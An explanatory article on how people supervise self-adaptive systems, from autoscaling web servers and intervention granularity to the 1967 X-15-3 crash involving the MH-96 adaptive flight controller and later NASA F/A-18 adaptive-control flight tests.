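# Human-in-the-loop control of adaptive autonomous systems: how finely to intervene, and how much a supervisor can understand

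## What an adaptive system changes, and where a person can step in

A self-adaptive system is a machine or program that changes its own behaviour, settings or structure while it runs, in response to what it observes. For example, some aircraft have flight controllers that retune themselves as the air thins, and data centres switch servers on and off as traffic changes. These changes are called adaptations, to distinguish them from the system's ordinary work. Most of these systems still have an operator, a person who supervises or assists while the system runs. Designers have to decide how large a step the operator approves or changes at a time (the granularity of intervention) and how much the operator has to understand about how the system works to do this well. The two choices affect each other. An operator who approves every small change needs little background but has to answer questions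 constantly. Setting only the limits reduces the number of questions, but requires the operator to foresee much more.

### A web service that adds its own servers

*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) defines a self-adaptive system by two principles. Seen from outside, it reaches its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human help. Inside, it has two parts. The managed system does the work that users want. The managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and changes the managed system to serve a set of goals.

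The division goes back at least to *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003). IBM, where both researchers worked, had warned in 2001 that software was growing too complex for even skilled staff to install, configure and tune. Kephart and Chess proposed computers that manage themselves once administrators have given them high-level objectives.

Znn.com, a news website that researchers use as a shared test problem, is a small example. Several servers hold the same pages, and a load balancer divides readers' requests among them. In cmu-able's *The Znn Self-Adaptive Exemplar*, the number of servers changes during operation to balance how busy the servers are against how long readers wait. The servers and the load balancer are the managed system. The managing system is an autoscaler, a program that decides how many servers should run.

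Kephart and Chess drew the managing part as a loop of four stages around a shared store of knowledge, and the initials of monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge give the design its name, MAPE-K. Suppose four servers are running at an average of 90 per cent of their processor capacity, and the operator has chosen a target of 60 per cent. The autoscaler first monitors, by collecting the load readings. It then analyses them: 90 is well above 60, so the pool is too small. Planning produces a new pool size. *Horizontal Pod Autoscaler*, a tutorial on Kubernetes (a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines), gives a formula simple enough to work by hand:

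new number = present number × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up

Here that is 4 × (90 ÷ 60) = 6. In the last stage, execution, the autoscaler starts two more servers and the load balancer begins sending them requests. The knowledge store holds the data the stages share, such as the target, the current pool size and recent readings.

Kubernetes' official documentation, *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives a default interval of 15 seconds between rounds of this loop. The operator also sets a minimum and maximum number of servers, and the autoscaler acts only between them, as the training company KodeKloud explains. If the maximum is ten and ten servers are already running at 90 per cent, the formula gives fifteen, but the pool stays at ten. The minimum and maximum are a simple example of a range of permitted change, a set of adaptations that somebody has approved in advance.

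The simplest planners follow a fixed rule. *Autoscaling*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of adding a server whenever processor use passes 80 per cent. Other planners compare options by their utility, a single number that scores how well each option meets a set of weighted goals. Mahdavi Hezavehi describes one for a server system, where utility combines the average time to serve a request with the money each option costs. Some planners also allow for the delay between starting an adaptation and seeing its effect. If a planner ignores the time a new server takes to start, it may order more servers than the site needs while the first ones are still loading.

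### Why a changing system is harder to supervise

An operator can learn how a fixed machine works once, and that knowledge stays correct unless they forget it. An adaptive system changes, so the operator's understanding of it can become wrong even if they forget nothing.

Suppose the news site's managing system can also replace video with plain text when the servers fall behind. A reader who requests the same page twice, five minutes apart, may get video the first time and text the second. An operator who loads the page and sees text cannot tell from that alone whether the video server has failed or the site has adapted. Faults are even harder to recognise if the managing system revises its own rules. For example, it might learn that traffic climbs before the evening news, and start servers at 65 per cent load instead of 80. An operator who learned the old threshold may then mistake a normal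 start for a fault, or dismiss a real fault as learned behaviour.

Adaptation can also hide failures. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automatic control can camouflage a failure. The controller compensates for each small disturbance, so no trend appears on the instruments until the disturbance is beyond control. On the news site, a programming error might slow every server a little more each hour. The autoscaler would add servers, so readers would notice nothing and the site would look healthy to the operator until the pool reached its maximum. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should monitor what they control for unusual movement, and that they should fail obviously.

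When several adaptive parts share an environment, each one adapts to the others. Kephart and Chess warned that the parts are not guaranteed to stabilize, even when outside conditions don't change, and that researchers had already observed instabilities. An operator who sees such an instability may look for an external cause that does not exist.

### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" can be a literal description. In a control diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, a loop from sensor to actuator is complete without a person, then expands to include one. *Humanwashing* (2026) reproduces the diagram in a critique of how loosely writers now use the phrase, arguing that placing a human "in" or "on" a loop tells a reader little about who controls what.

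*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop, roughly by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process waits until the person acts. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by default, but the person can prevent, change or override the result. The two can look almost alike on screen. An operator who sees "Start two more servers?" with an approval button is in the loop, while one who sees "Starting two more servers in 30 seconds" with a cancel button is on it. If the operator is away, the site stays overloaded in the first case and gets the extra servers in the second.

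A person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, which puts the driver in the loop, but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, which puts the driver on the loop. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override. If the driver can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand, Baum and Laux count this as a third kind of control, which they call anticipatory. The person limits what the system may do and revises the limits after seeing how it behaves. They class this as a form of being on the loop, but it is worth treating separately for adaptive systems because it may be the only kind of control that a person can apply in time.

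Each position has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving every decision as the strongest but slowest control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring keeps the system fast, but the person watching becomes less vigilant over time. A person who only sets objectives and reviews overall performance can cover a large system but learns late about harm to any individual.

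Industry seems to lean towards having people monitor adaptive systems. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) draws on a survey of 113 practitioners and concludes that people should supervise adaptation without constantly taking part in it, to avoid becoming a bottleneck. The evidence for this is weaker than the survey's size suggests. When practitioners named opportunities that industry had yet to exploit, five of the coded answers concerned human involvement, compared with 26 for system activities such as autoscaling.

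Researchers also disagree about what approval achieves. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux in placing oversight proper on the loop. On this view, an approver whose signature the process requires is part of that process, and a routine signature does not by itself amount to oversight. One person can both approve and oversee, but the design has to give that person the means to oversee.

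### Supervisory control and degrees of automation

Sheridan, who taught mechanical engineering at MIT, called this general arrangement supervisory control. People program a computer from time to time and receive information from it continually, while the computer closes the control loop by reading the sensors and driving the machinery without waiting for them. This suits remote robots especially well, because a communication delay slows the operator's instructions but not the fast onboard feedback that keeps the robot stable. The autoscaler's operator is a supervisor in this sense, setting a target and leaving the 15-second rounds to the software.

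Sheridan and William Verplank also ranked the possible divisions of labour on a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. A single scale was too coarse, because a system can be highly automatic in one respect and manual in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. These correspond closely to monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The news site could automate the first two completely, have software propose a pool size, and leave the start command to a person.

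Parasuraman and colleagues would judge such a design first by its effects on people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skills. Their model considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action second. Baum and Laux object to the scale itself because it treats the step from level five to level six as just one more increment. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, but at level six it acts unless the human vetoes in time, so the person is no longer necessary.

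Kephart and Chess expected administrators to move in stages toward making fewer, broader decisions. Software would first only gather information for them, then suggest actions, and later make the lower-level decisions itself.

### Six sizes of intervention

Degrees of automation describe how a person and a machine share a decision, but not how big the decision is. On the news site, a person could control anything from one server to the limits on how the whole site may change itself.

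| What the person handles in one step | On the news site | What the person must understand | How often the need arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | Approve the start of one server | The present load, and what one more server does and costs | At every change, perhaps dozens of times in a busy hour |
| A plan | Approve "two more servers, text-only pages until they are ready, then video again" | How the steps depend on one another, and what follows if one fails | Once for each surge in traffic |
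| An answer to a question | State whether a surge comes from readers or from an attack | The fact in question, and very little about the autoscaler | Whenever the system lacks a fact and detects the lack |
| A setting or goal | Lower the target load from 60 to 50 per cent, or give cost more weight | How the setting shapes many later adaptations | When budgets, traffic or priorities shift |
| The range of permitted change | Allow between two and ten servers, and never allow the login check to go off | The worst result anywhere inside the range | Before launch and at each review |
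| A full stop | Freeze the autoscaler, or take the site down | Whether stopping is safe, and what state it leaves behind | Rarely, and at short notice |

Asking an operator to approve every action can produce too many requests, even though it looks like the safest choice. A loop that runs every 15 seconds makes 240 checks an hour. Most of these change nothing, but a day of uneven traffic can still produce a long series of nearly identical requests, each of which loses its value if the operator takes several minutes to answer. Developers face the same problem when they approve a coding agent's commands one at a time. Approving a whole plan reduces the number of requests and shows how the steps fit together, but the plan depends on a forecast, and the traffic may have changed by the third step.

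A system asks a question, rather than requesting approval, when it needs information it does not have. Handing over a decision this way is called escalation. It takes little effort from the operator, who may know that a celebrity has just died and that the surge in traffic is therefore real. But it only works if the system detects that it lacks the information. An autoscaler that is not designed to consider attacks will buy servers to handle an attacker's traffic without asking the operator.

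A mistake in a goal has much wider effects than a mistake in a single action. Kephart and Chess wrote that self-managing systems would reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the consequences of errors in specifying goals, and that such errors would be hard to trace because a goal affects behaviour only indirectly. Suppose the operator types a target of 6 per cent instead of 60. With four servers at 90 per cent load, the formula now asks for 60 servers, but the permitted range limits this to ten. Because the range holds even when the goal is wrong, there is good reason to set the two separately, and perhaps to have different people set them.

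Setting the range is the most demanding of the six, because the person has to judge combinations that have never occurred, and the approval then covers all of them. For example, a person might approve ten servers as affordable and text-only pages as acceptable, without considering that running ten servers to deliver text-only pages for a month would waste money.

Even stopping an adaptive system takes some understanding, because "stop" can mean halting the adaptation or halting the work. Freezing the autoscaler leaves the site running at its present size, which may be wrong within the hour. Taking the site down stops the work. Bainbridge observed that automatic shutdown is the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it.

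People also forget to turn a system back on after stopping it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake assistant because it brakes needlessly when cars join the motorway in front of them, and then sometimes fail to switch it on again. Herrmann's remedy is a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it resumes and signals that it has. On this view, an intervention is temporary by definition. A permanent change is a reconfiguration, which has wider consequences for everyone who uses the system and is needed if drivers press the button at every motorway entrance.

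Herrmann also ranks interventions by mental effort, in six levels that run from a pause, through taking over and changing thresholds, to managing side effects across several processes. Herrmann based the ranking on a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it on operators. It does distinguish interventions that are the same size but take different amounts of effort. Rejecting a single warning takes almost no effort, but rejecting it to find out whether it was right means watching the machine and interpreting the result.

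Designers can combine interventions of different sizes, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching them to the stakes. The news site might grow freely to ten servers, announce any growth from ten to twenty so that an operator can cancel it, and wait for approval to grow beyond twenty. Most of what matters about such an arrangement is what adapts, what a person can approve or change in one step, what that person can see, and how much time there is.

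### What happens to people who only watch

The further an operator's control moves from single actions, the less the operator has to do between decisions. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that this undermines the operator's ability to do the tasks that remain. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also take over when the automation fails.

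Operators need manual skill to take over, and that skill decays without use. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with a minimum of actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be no more skilled than an inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need more skill than average when they are out of practice.

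Knowledge also fades without use. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

People who only monitor a process also lose awareness of its present state. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and half-made decisions, which no instrument displays. A monitor who must act at once has none of these and works from minimum information. Later researchers called the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Humanwashing* separates a control loop from an information loop in this literature, which is useful because a person can lose control of a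 process and still receive every reading from it.

Bainbridge cited experiments from the 1940s and 1950s showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

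Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should determine which decisions to accept.

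Hiring less skilled people as monitors to save money fails because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates, they would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. Bainbridge went further and suggested that the most successful automation, which almost never needs help, may call for the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's argument rests on other people's studies, whose results are mixed. In one, manual control beat the autopilot on a simple task, but the autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using autopilot planned less deeply when the environment was abnormal but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation therefore does not always make operators less engaged, and its effect depends on both workload and the kind of problem. Bainbridge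 proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. With an adaptive system, hands-on control also lets the operator see how the system behaves now. A simulator would have to be updated as the system changes, or operators would practise on outdated behaviour.

### What it is doing, why, and what it will do next

Operators of adaptive systems may need three kinds of information, and a display that supplies only one can easily seem to supply all three.

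The first is what the system is doing. On the news site this means six servers, an average load of 62 per cent, and text-only pages since five past twelve. A conventional dashboard is likely to leave out the switch to text-only pages, because it is an adaptation and dashboards mostly report performance. Bainbridge recommended that displays show target values beside the measured ones, so that the operator can see what the automation is meant to achieve. In an adaptive system the targets may also have changed, and the display has to show that too.

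A person who steps in also needs to know why the system acted as it did. Herrmann imagines a self-parking car about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can take the wheel, but should also know whether a dirty camera is to blame or the car lacks the information that such soil needs protection, because cleaning the lens fixes only the first problem. An operator who sees the news site switch to text likewise needs to know whether the cause was heavy traffic, a faulty load reading or a new rule. Bainbridge concluded that if operators are expected to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back to the point of disagreement.

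What the system will do next is often the most useful of the three and the hardest to supply. For example, an operator who is told "Video returns when load stays below 50 per cent for five minutes" can decide not to intervene. A system that follows a fixed rule can state this, but a managing system that is still learning can only forecast its own behaviour, and the forecast may no longer hold after the next adaptation.

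The size of the intervention largely determines which of these the operator needs. Knowing what the system is doing is often enough to justify a stop, and answering a question about an attack takes even less. To change a goal, the operator has to know why the system is behaving as it is, since they must identify which goal produced the unwanted behaviour. To approve a plan or a permitted range, they have to know what the system will do next, which for a range means what it would do under conditions that have not yet arisen. In *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat transparency as one of three design principles for people on the loop, along with learning users' preferences and dividing work between human and machine, and they suggest language models could explain logs and decision models to operators. Better explanations may not be enough, however.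 Bainbridge suspected that people remember what they have had to work out, and that a display clear enough to read without thought might leave an operator knowing less about the process when the display fails.

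## A pilot and an adaptive flight controller: the X-15 crash of 1967 and later F/A-18 tests

An aircraft that flies from thick air to near vacuum and back needs a controller whose settings change along the way. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, made this trip in about 12 minutes. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, its rocket engine carried it as high as 354,200 feet, and the pilot glided it back to a landing. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains, which set how strongly the stability system reacts to error. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96 that set the gains itself. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014)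 calls it the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### How the MH-96 set its own gain

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights of the MH-96. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, such as a roll of ten degrees per second. A simple model converted the command into the smooth response the designers wanted, and the controller compared that response with the aircraft's measured rotation. It multiplied the difference by the gain to set how far the control surfaces on the tail moved. With a gain of 0.5, for example, an aircraft rolling ten degrees per second too slowly would get five degrees of tail movement.

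Those five degrees turn the aircraft sharply in thick air but do almost nothing in the thin air near the top of the flight. A controller therefore needs a high gain in thin air to have any effect. The same gain is dangerous in thick air because the surfaces take time to move. A strong correction arrives late and pushes the aircraft past its target, the controller makes an equally strong correction the other way, and the aircraft starts to oscillate.

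The MH-96 used this oscillation to find the right gain. It raised the gain until a small, fast oscillation appeared, which meant the system was on the verge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Engineers call a self-sustaining oscillation of steady size a limit cycle, and the gain at which it starts the critical gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper, reconstruct the rule as:

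y = |G·δ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output and G is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear. The bars mean absolute value, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative.

This suited the X-15 because the controller did not need to measure airspeed or altitude, and its designers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable even after engineers changed its stability so much that a pilot could not control it unaided. Pilots rated the X-15-3 about the same as the other two aircraft in most phases of flight, but better in thin air, where it damped unwanted motion before the heavy loads of re-entry began.

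The MH-96 controller also removed cues that pilots were used to. Lowering the landing gear normally tips an aircraft's nose a little, which confirms that the gear has moved. The controller cancelled the tipping. It also cancelled the change in stick force by which pilots feel the aircraft slowing down, and some pilots set a false nose-down trim before landing to restore it. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the adaptive gain compensated.

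In practice the gain was often wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's inputs could push it too low. During re-entry it tended to stay too high, because play in the mechanical linkages delayed its fall from the maximum it had reached in thin air. Pilots usually could not feel the difference. But on two flights, a fairly modest command at excessive gain required the tail surfaces to move faster than they could. These surfaces controlled both pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so pitch used up all the available movement and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

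### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a 2014 NASA analysis by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline to the second. Adams's X-15 left the B-52 at 10:30:07 with every system working. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe on the right wingtip began to arc. Nobody had used the probe on a high-altitude flight before. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes and put noise into all the data the aircraft sent to the ground.

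At 10:31:28 Adams reported two warning lights, one for the computer that processed flight data and one for the instruments. Six seconds later he switched the attitude indicator, the main instrument for showing which way the aircraft was pointing, to a second mode that pilots used only occasionally, for precise tracking. The needles meant different things in the two modes, so the pilot had to remember which mode was on or check a switch and a small light. A mistake is dangerous because a correction that centres a needle in one mode can turn the aircraft the wrong way in the other.

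Adams then rocked the wings, as planned, so that a camera could scan the horizon. NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a short biography, records that the rocking was two or three times too large and that the nose then began to drift to the right. The electrical trouble may have made the aircraft harder to control. Above the atmosphere the X-15 steered with small rockets, which the MH-96 engaged when its gain was high, so noise that lowered the gain could also interrupt the rockets. Barshi and colleagues describe the rockets as intermittent during this manoeuvre. Adams also reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation.

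At the peak, 266,000 feet, the nose pointed 15 degrees to the right of the flight path. At 10:33:05 Adams took the left-hand stick, which worked the rockets directly, but did not correct the error. The evidence suggests he responded to the attitude indicator as if it were in its normal mode. Soon the aircraft was descending sideways. At 10:34:01, at about 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound, Adams radioed that he was in a spin.

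The controllers on the ground did not expect this, because they had no display of the aircraft's heading, the direction its nose pointed. Less than 40 seconds before the spin call, they had told Adams that he was in "real good shape". Earlier they had told him several times that he was on heading, presumably meaning his path over the ground. Two seconds after his first spin call, they were still telling him to put the experiment away and turn on the camera.

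No one had worked out how to recover an X-15 from a spin. Adams held the controls against it, and after three turns the aircraft came out at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive. According to NASA's biography, he had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The gain needed to fall because air pressure was rising fast, but it did not. The aircraft pitched up and down until the forces exceeded 15 times gravity, and it began to break up at 10:34:54. The biography puts the breakup more than ten minutes after launch, but this does not fit a dive of 160,000 feet per minute.

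The MH-96 adapted its gains in pitch, roll and yaw (the swing of the nose left or right). In one step, Adams could take manual control of the rockets or turn the adaptive system off. He could see the aircraft's attitude and several warning lights, but the effect of a wrong gain was usually too subtle for a pilot to notice. He had about two and a half minutes between the first warning lights and the spin, and 17 seconds between the start of the oscillation and the breakup.

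### What the investigators concluded and what later analysts added

NASA and the Air Force set up an accident board, which took two months to report and relied heavily on film from a cockpit camera. It concluded that Adams let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread his display and possibly had vertigo. The electrical disturbance had made the controls less effective and added to his workload, and the MH-96 then caused the breakup. The board recommended adding a heading display to the control room and medically testing future X-15 pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

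NASA's engineers explained the last stage in more detail in a 1971 report. The gain changer worked by detecting small oscillations in a narrow frequency range. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask those oscillations, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. Once the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed, they lagged so far behind the commands that the oscillation sustained itself. According to the report, demands in one axis then left no control in the other, as on the two earlier flights.

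Barshi and colleagues shifted much of the responsibility away from Adams. They say one underlying cause was that managers did not require environmental tests of experimental equipment such as the probe. They also fault the aircraft's design and the ground controllers for not alerting Adams to possible control problems and false data. The controllers had plenty of warning, since the data from the aircraft became erratic a minute after launch and disagreed with radar, and during the wing-rocking somebody in the control room reported that Adams was having trouble with the controls. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been saved if the controllers had aborted it at that stage.

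The two accounts also differ on what Adams could have known. NASA's biography calls his lack of awareness puzzling because the cockpit instruments were working accurately. Barshi and colleagues point out that Adams had no reliable backup for his instruments at high altitude once the flight-data computer malfunctioned, and they found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2015) similarly argue in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that electrical, control and instrument failures shaped his decisions. The misread display seems well supported and vertigo speculative.

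To take manual control, Adams had to take the left-hand stick and separately turn off the MH-96. The evidence indicates that, under extreme workload, he took the stick but forgot to turn off the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues think that turning it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. A single switch for both actions might have been safer, although it would also have removed the MH-96's help when Adams may have needed it.

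Dydek and colleagues tested a different explanation by simulating the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft then drifted to about 15 degrees off heading, spun, and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. They chose the 80 per cent figure themselves and reconstructed events from the radio transcript, because they had no recorded flight data. The simulation therefore shows only that a sudden loss of control effectiveness could have produced much of the accident.

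They also replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same simulated failure. They concluded that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely. The evidence does not support a claim this strong, because an automatic controller that followed the planned path stood in for the pilot in the simulation, so nobody could misread a display or forget a switch. The same researchers were more cautious in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they ask how the interaction between controller and aircraft might have led to the crash. Their newer design accounts for limits on how far the control surfaces can move, and they base it on a mathematical theory of stability.

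### When the pilot and the controller both adapt

A pilot is also an adaptive controller. Suppose damage halves an aircraft's response, so an inch of stick rolls it at 5 degrees per second instead of 10. The pilot compensates by moving the stick two inches. Meanwhile, the controller doubles its own output to restore the old response. Either correction would have worked alone, but together they produce 20 degrees per second when the pilot wanted 10. The pilot reverses sharply, which creates a new error, and the controller adjusts to that as well. If the corrections keep growing or arriving late, the result is a pilot-in-the-loop oscillation, in which the pilot's efforts to steady the aircraft keep it swinging.

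Engineers found a mild case while developing the MH-96. At high altitude, a sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain enough to disengage the steering rockets briefly, just when the pilot was asking for more control. They filtered the pilot's slow, large inputs out of the signal that set the gain. The oscillation that destroyed the X-15-3 seems to have been different, since it involved the controller and the tail surfaces and could continue without pilot input.

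In 2011, NASA used a modified F/A-18 fighter to study the interaction between pilot and controller directly. By then, many researchers were working on model reference adaptive control, in which the controller compares the aircraft's response with a mathematical model of the desired response and changes its own settings to reduce the difference. The MH-96 also followed a model, but it set its gain by detecting oscillation instead of using this difference.

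Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, give the equations. For roll, where each quantity is a single number, the reference model is:

dxₘ/dt = Aₘ·xₘ + Bₘ·r

The desired roll rate is xₘ, and dxₘ/dt is how fast it changes. The pilot's command is r, and Bₘ sets how strongly the aircraft should respond to it. Aₘ is a negative number that represents damping, the tendency of a roll to die away when the pilot centres the stick. The real aircraft follows a similar equation:

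dx/dt = A·x + Bₘ·(u − σ)

Here x is the actual roll rate, A is the actual damping, u is the total command to the aircraft and σ is an outside disturbance. The controller does not have the true values of A and σ, so it computes the command from estimates:

u = r + θ̂·x + σ̂

The disturbance estimate is σ̂. The other estimate, θ̂, stands for the mismatch in damping, whose true value is θ = (Aₘ − A) ÷ Bₘ. If both estimates are correct, the errors cancel and the aircraft behaves exactly like the reference model. In the simplest version, the controller updates θ̂ by this rule:

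dθ̂/dt = Γ·P·Bₘ·x·(xₘ − x)

The learning rate, Γ, sets how fast the controller adapts, and P is a positive weight that the designers calculate from the reference model and a tuning constant.

Suppose Aₘ is −2 and Bₘ is 1, and damage changes A to +0.34. A roll now grows by itself instead of dying away. The true mismatch is −2 − 0.34 = −2.34. When the damaged aircraft rolls to the right faster than the model, x is positive and xₘ − x is negative, so the rule lowers θ̂. Once θ̂ reaches −2.34, the controller supplies the missing damping and the total returns to −2.

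### Three controllers and four simulated faults

NASA had already flown a more elaborate adaptive system on an F-15. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe its neural network as software that stored the aircraft's measured responses and used them to alter the control gains. The F/A-18 project looked for a simpler design, because engineers have to show that a flight controller behaves safely in every situation and each adaptive part adds to that work. When Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues reported their tests in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft.

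The engineers started with a conventional controller that did not adapt. It used stored tables of the aircraft's aerodynamics to calculate how far to move each surface. They added three versions of adaptation:

- The simple version effectively adapted one number in pitch and one in roll, using the rule above.
- The intermediate version adapted the same numbers, but slowed its learning during large motions and had an extra term to damp swings in the estimates. The engineers added these because the simple version had adapted too far in the simulator when pilots made rapid commands.
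- The full version also estimated the disturbance σ in each axis.

Pilots flew behind another aircraft at 25,000 feet and tried to move quickly to a target position and hold it. In the formation tests that used the faults from Schaefer and colleagues, the pilot pressed a button once to introduce the simulated fault and again to turn on the adaptive controller. The pilot could therefore accept or reject adaptation as a whole, but did not approve individual changes to the estimates. The pilot learned about those changes mostly from how the aircraft felt, while engineers received the internal values by radio.

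Pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Level 1 covers ratings of 1 to 3, where the aircraft needs no improvement, and Level 2 covers 4 to 6.

| Simulated fault | Number of pilots | Ratings with adaptation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One for all versions | The simple and intermediate versions stayed at Level 1. The full version got a 5 for reaching the target. | Hanson and colleagues |
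| Pitch damping reduced by 80% | Two | All versions helped in reaching the target, with little difference between them. They helped little or not at all in holding it. | Hanson and colleagues |
| Roll damping reduced by 117%, so that rolls grow | Two | All versions helped in reaching the target. The full version restored Level 1 for holding it. | Hanson and colleagues |
| Sideways stick movement also commands pitch | Three | Ratings generally improved with complexity. For holding the target, the full version matched the undamaged aircraft. | Schaefer and colleagues |
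| Left half of the tail frozen | Two | No version reached Level 1 for reaching the target. Results for holding it were mixed. | Schaefer and colleagues |

The simple version of the adaptive controller was easier to fly on the healthy aircraft but not, in general, on the damaged one. The full version made an extra estimate that was useful when sideways stick movements disturbed the pitch. On the healthy aircraft, that estimate kept changing during quick manoeuvres and altered how the aircraft responded to the stick. The pilot reported more bobbing than expected and had to ease off to let the aircraft settle. The simple version helped less with some faults but had no significant side effects. Side effects on a healthy aircraft matter because nearly every flight is made without damage, though a system the pilot turns on only in an emergency would avoid most of them.

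The most serious problem occurred with the intermediate version and reduced roll damping. The F/A-18 flew into the swirling air behind the other aircraft's wingtip, which pushed it steadily to one side. The estimate θ̂ had already reached the right value to cancel the fault, but the steady push kept xₘ − x positive, so the rule raised θ̂ whenever the roll rate x was also positive. In the example above, this would take θ̂ from −2.34 up to zero, which brings the fault back, and then to +2.34, which roughly doubles it. On the real aircraft, the two surges began about two seconds apart. The pilot and the aircraft went into a severe oscillation, and the pilot had to repeat the test. The published rating comes from the second attempt, which the pilot may have flown more gently, so it probably overstates the controller's performance.

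The controller had no separate estimate for a disturbance, so it treated the effect of the wake as a change in the aircraft's damping. The full version did have such an estimate, which may be why it performed better with this fault. Hanson and colleagues propose filtering out steady errors before they reach the roll estimate, a method that had already worked in pitch.

Engineers often judge adaptive controllers by how closely the aircraft follows the reference model, but the pilots' ratings did not always match this measure. With reduced pitch damping, the intermediate version returned one pilot's tracking error to about that of a healthy aircraft. The pilot still rated it 5, compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft, and complained of a figure-eight motion. Both pilots who flew with this fault found all three adaptive versions hard to predict. With the frozen tail, one pilot said the full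 version felt like a normal F/A-18 apart from some sensitivity in pitch, while the other still found the adaptive versions unpredictable.

Schaefer and colleagues also measured how the pilots adapted. When sideways stick movements caused unwanted pitching, pilots learned to add an opposite pitch command. With the full version, one pilot needed only about half as much compensation, and the other two showed the same trend. Another pilot liked to move the stick around before each test to get a feel for the aircraft, but these movements also caused the controller to adapt slightly, so the aircraft handled a little differently by the time the test began.

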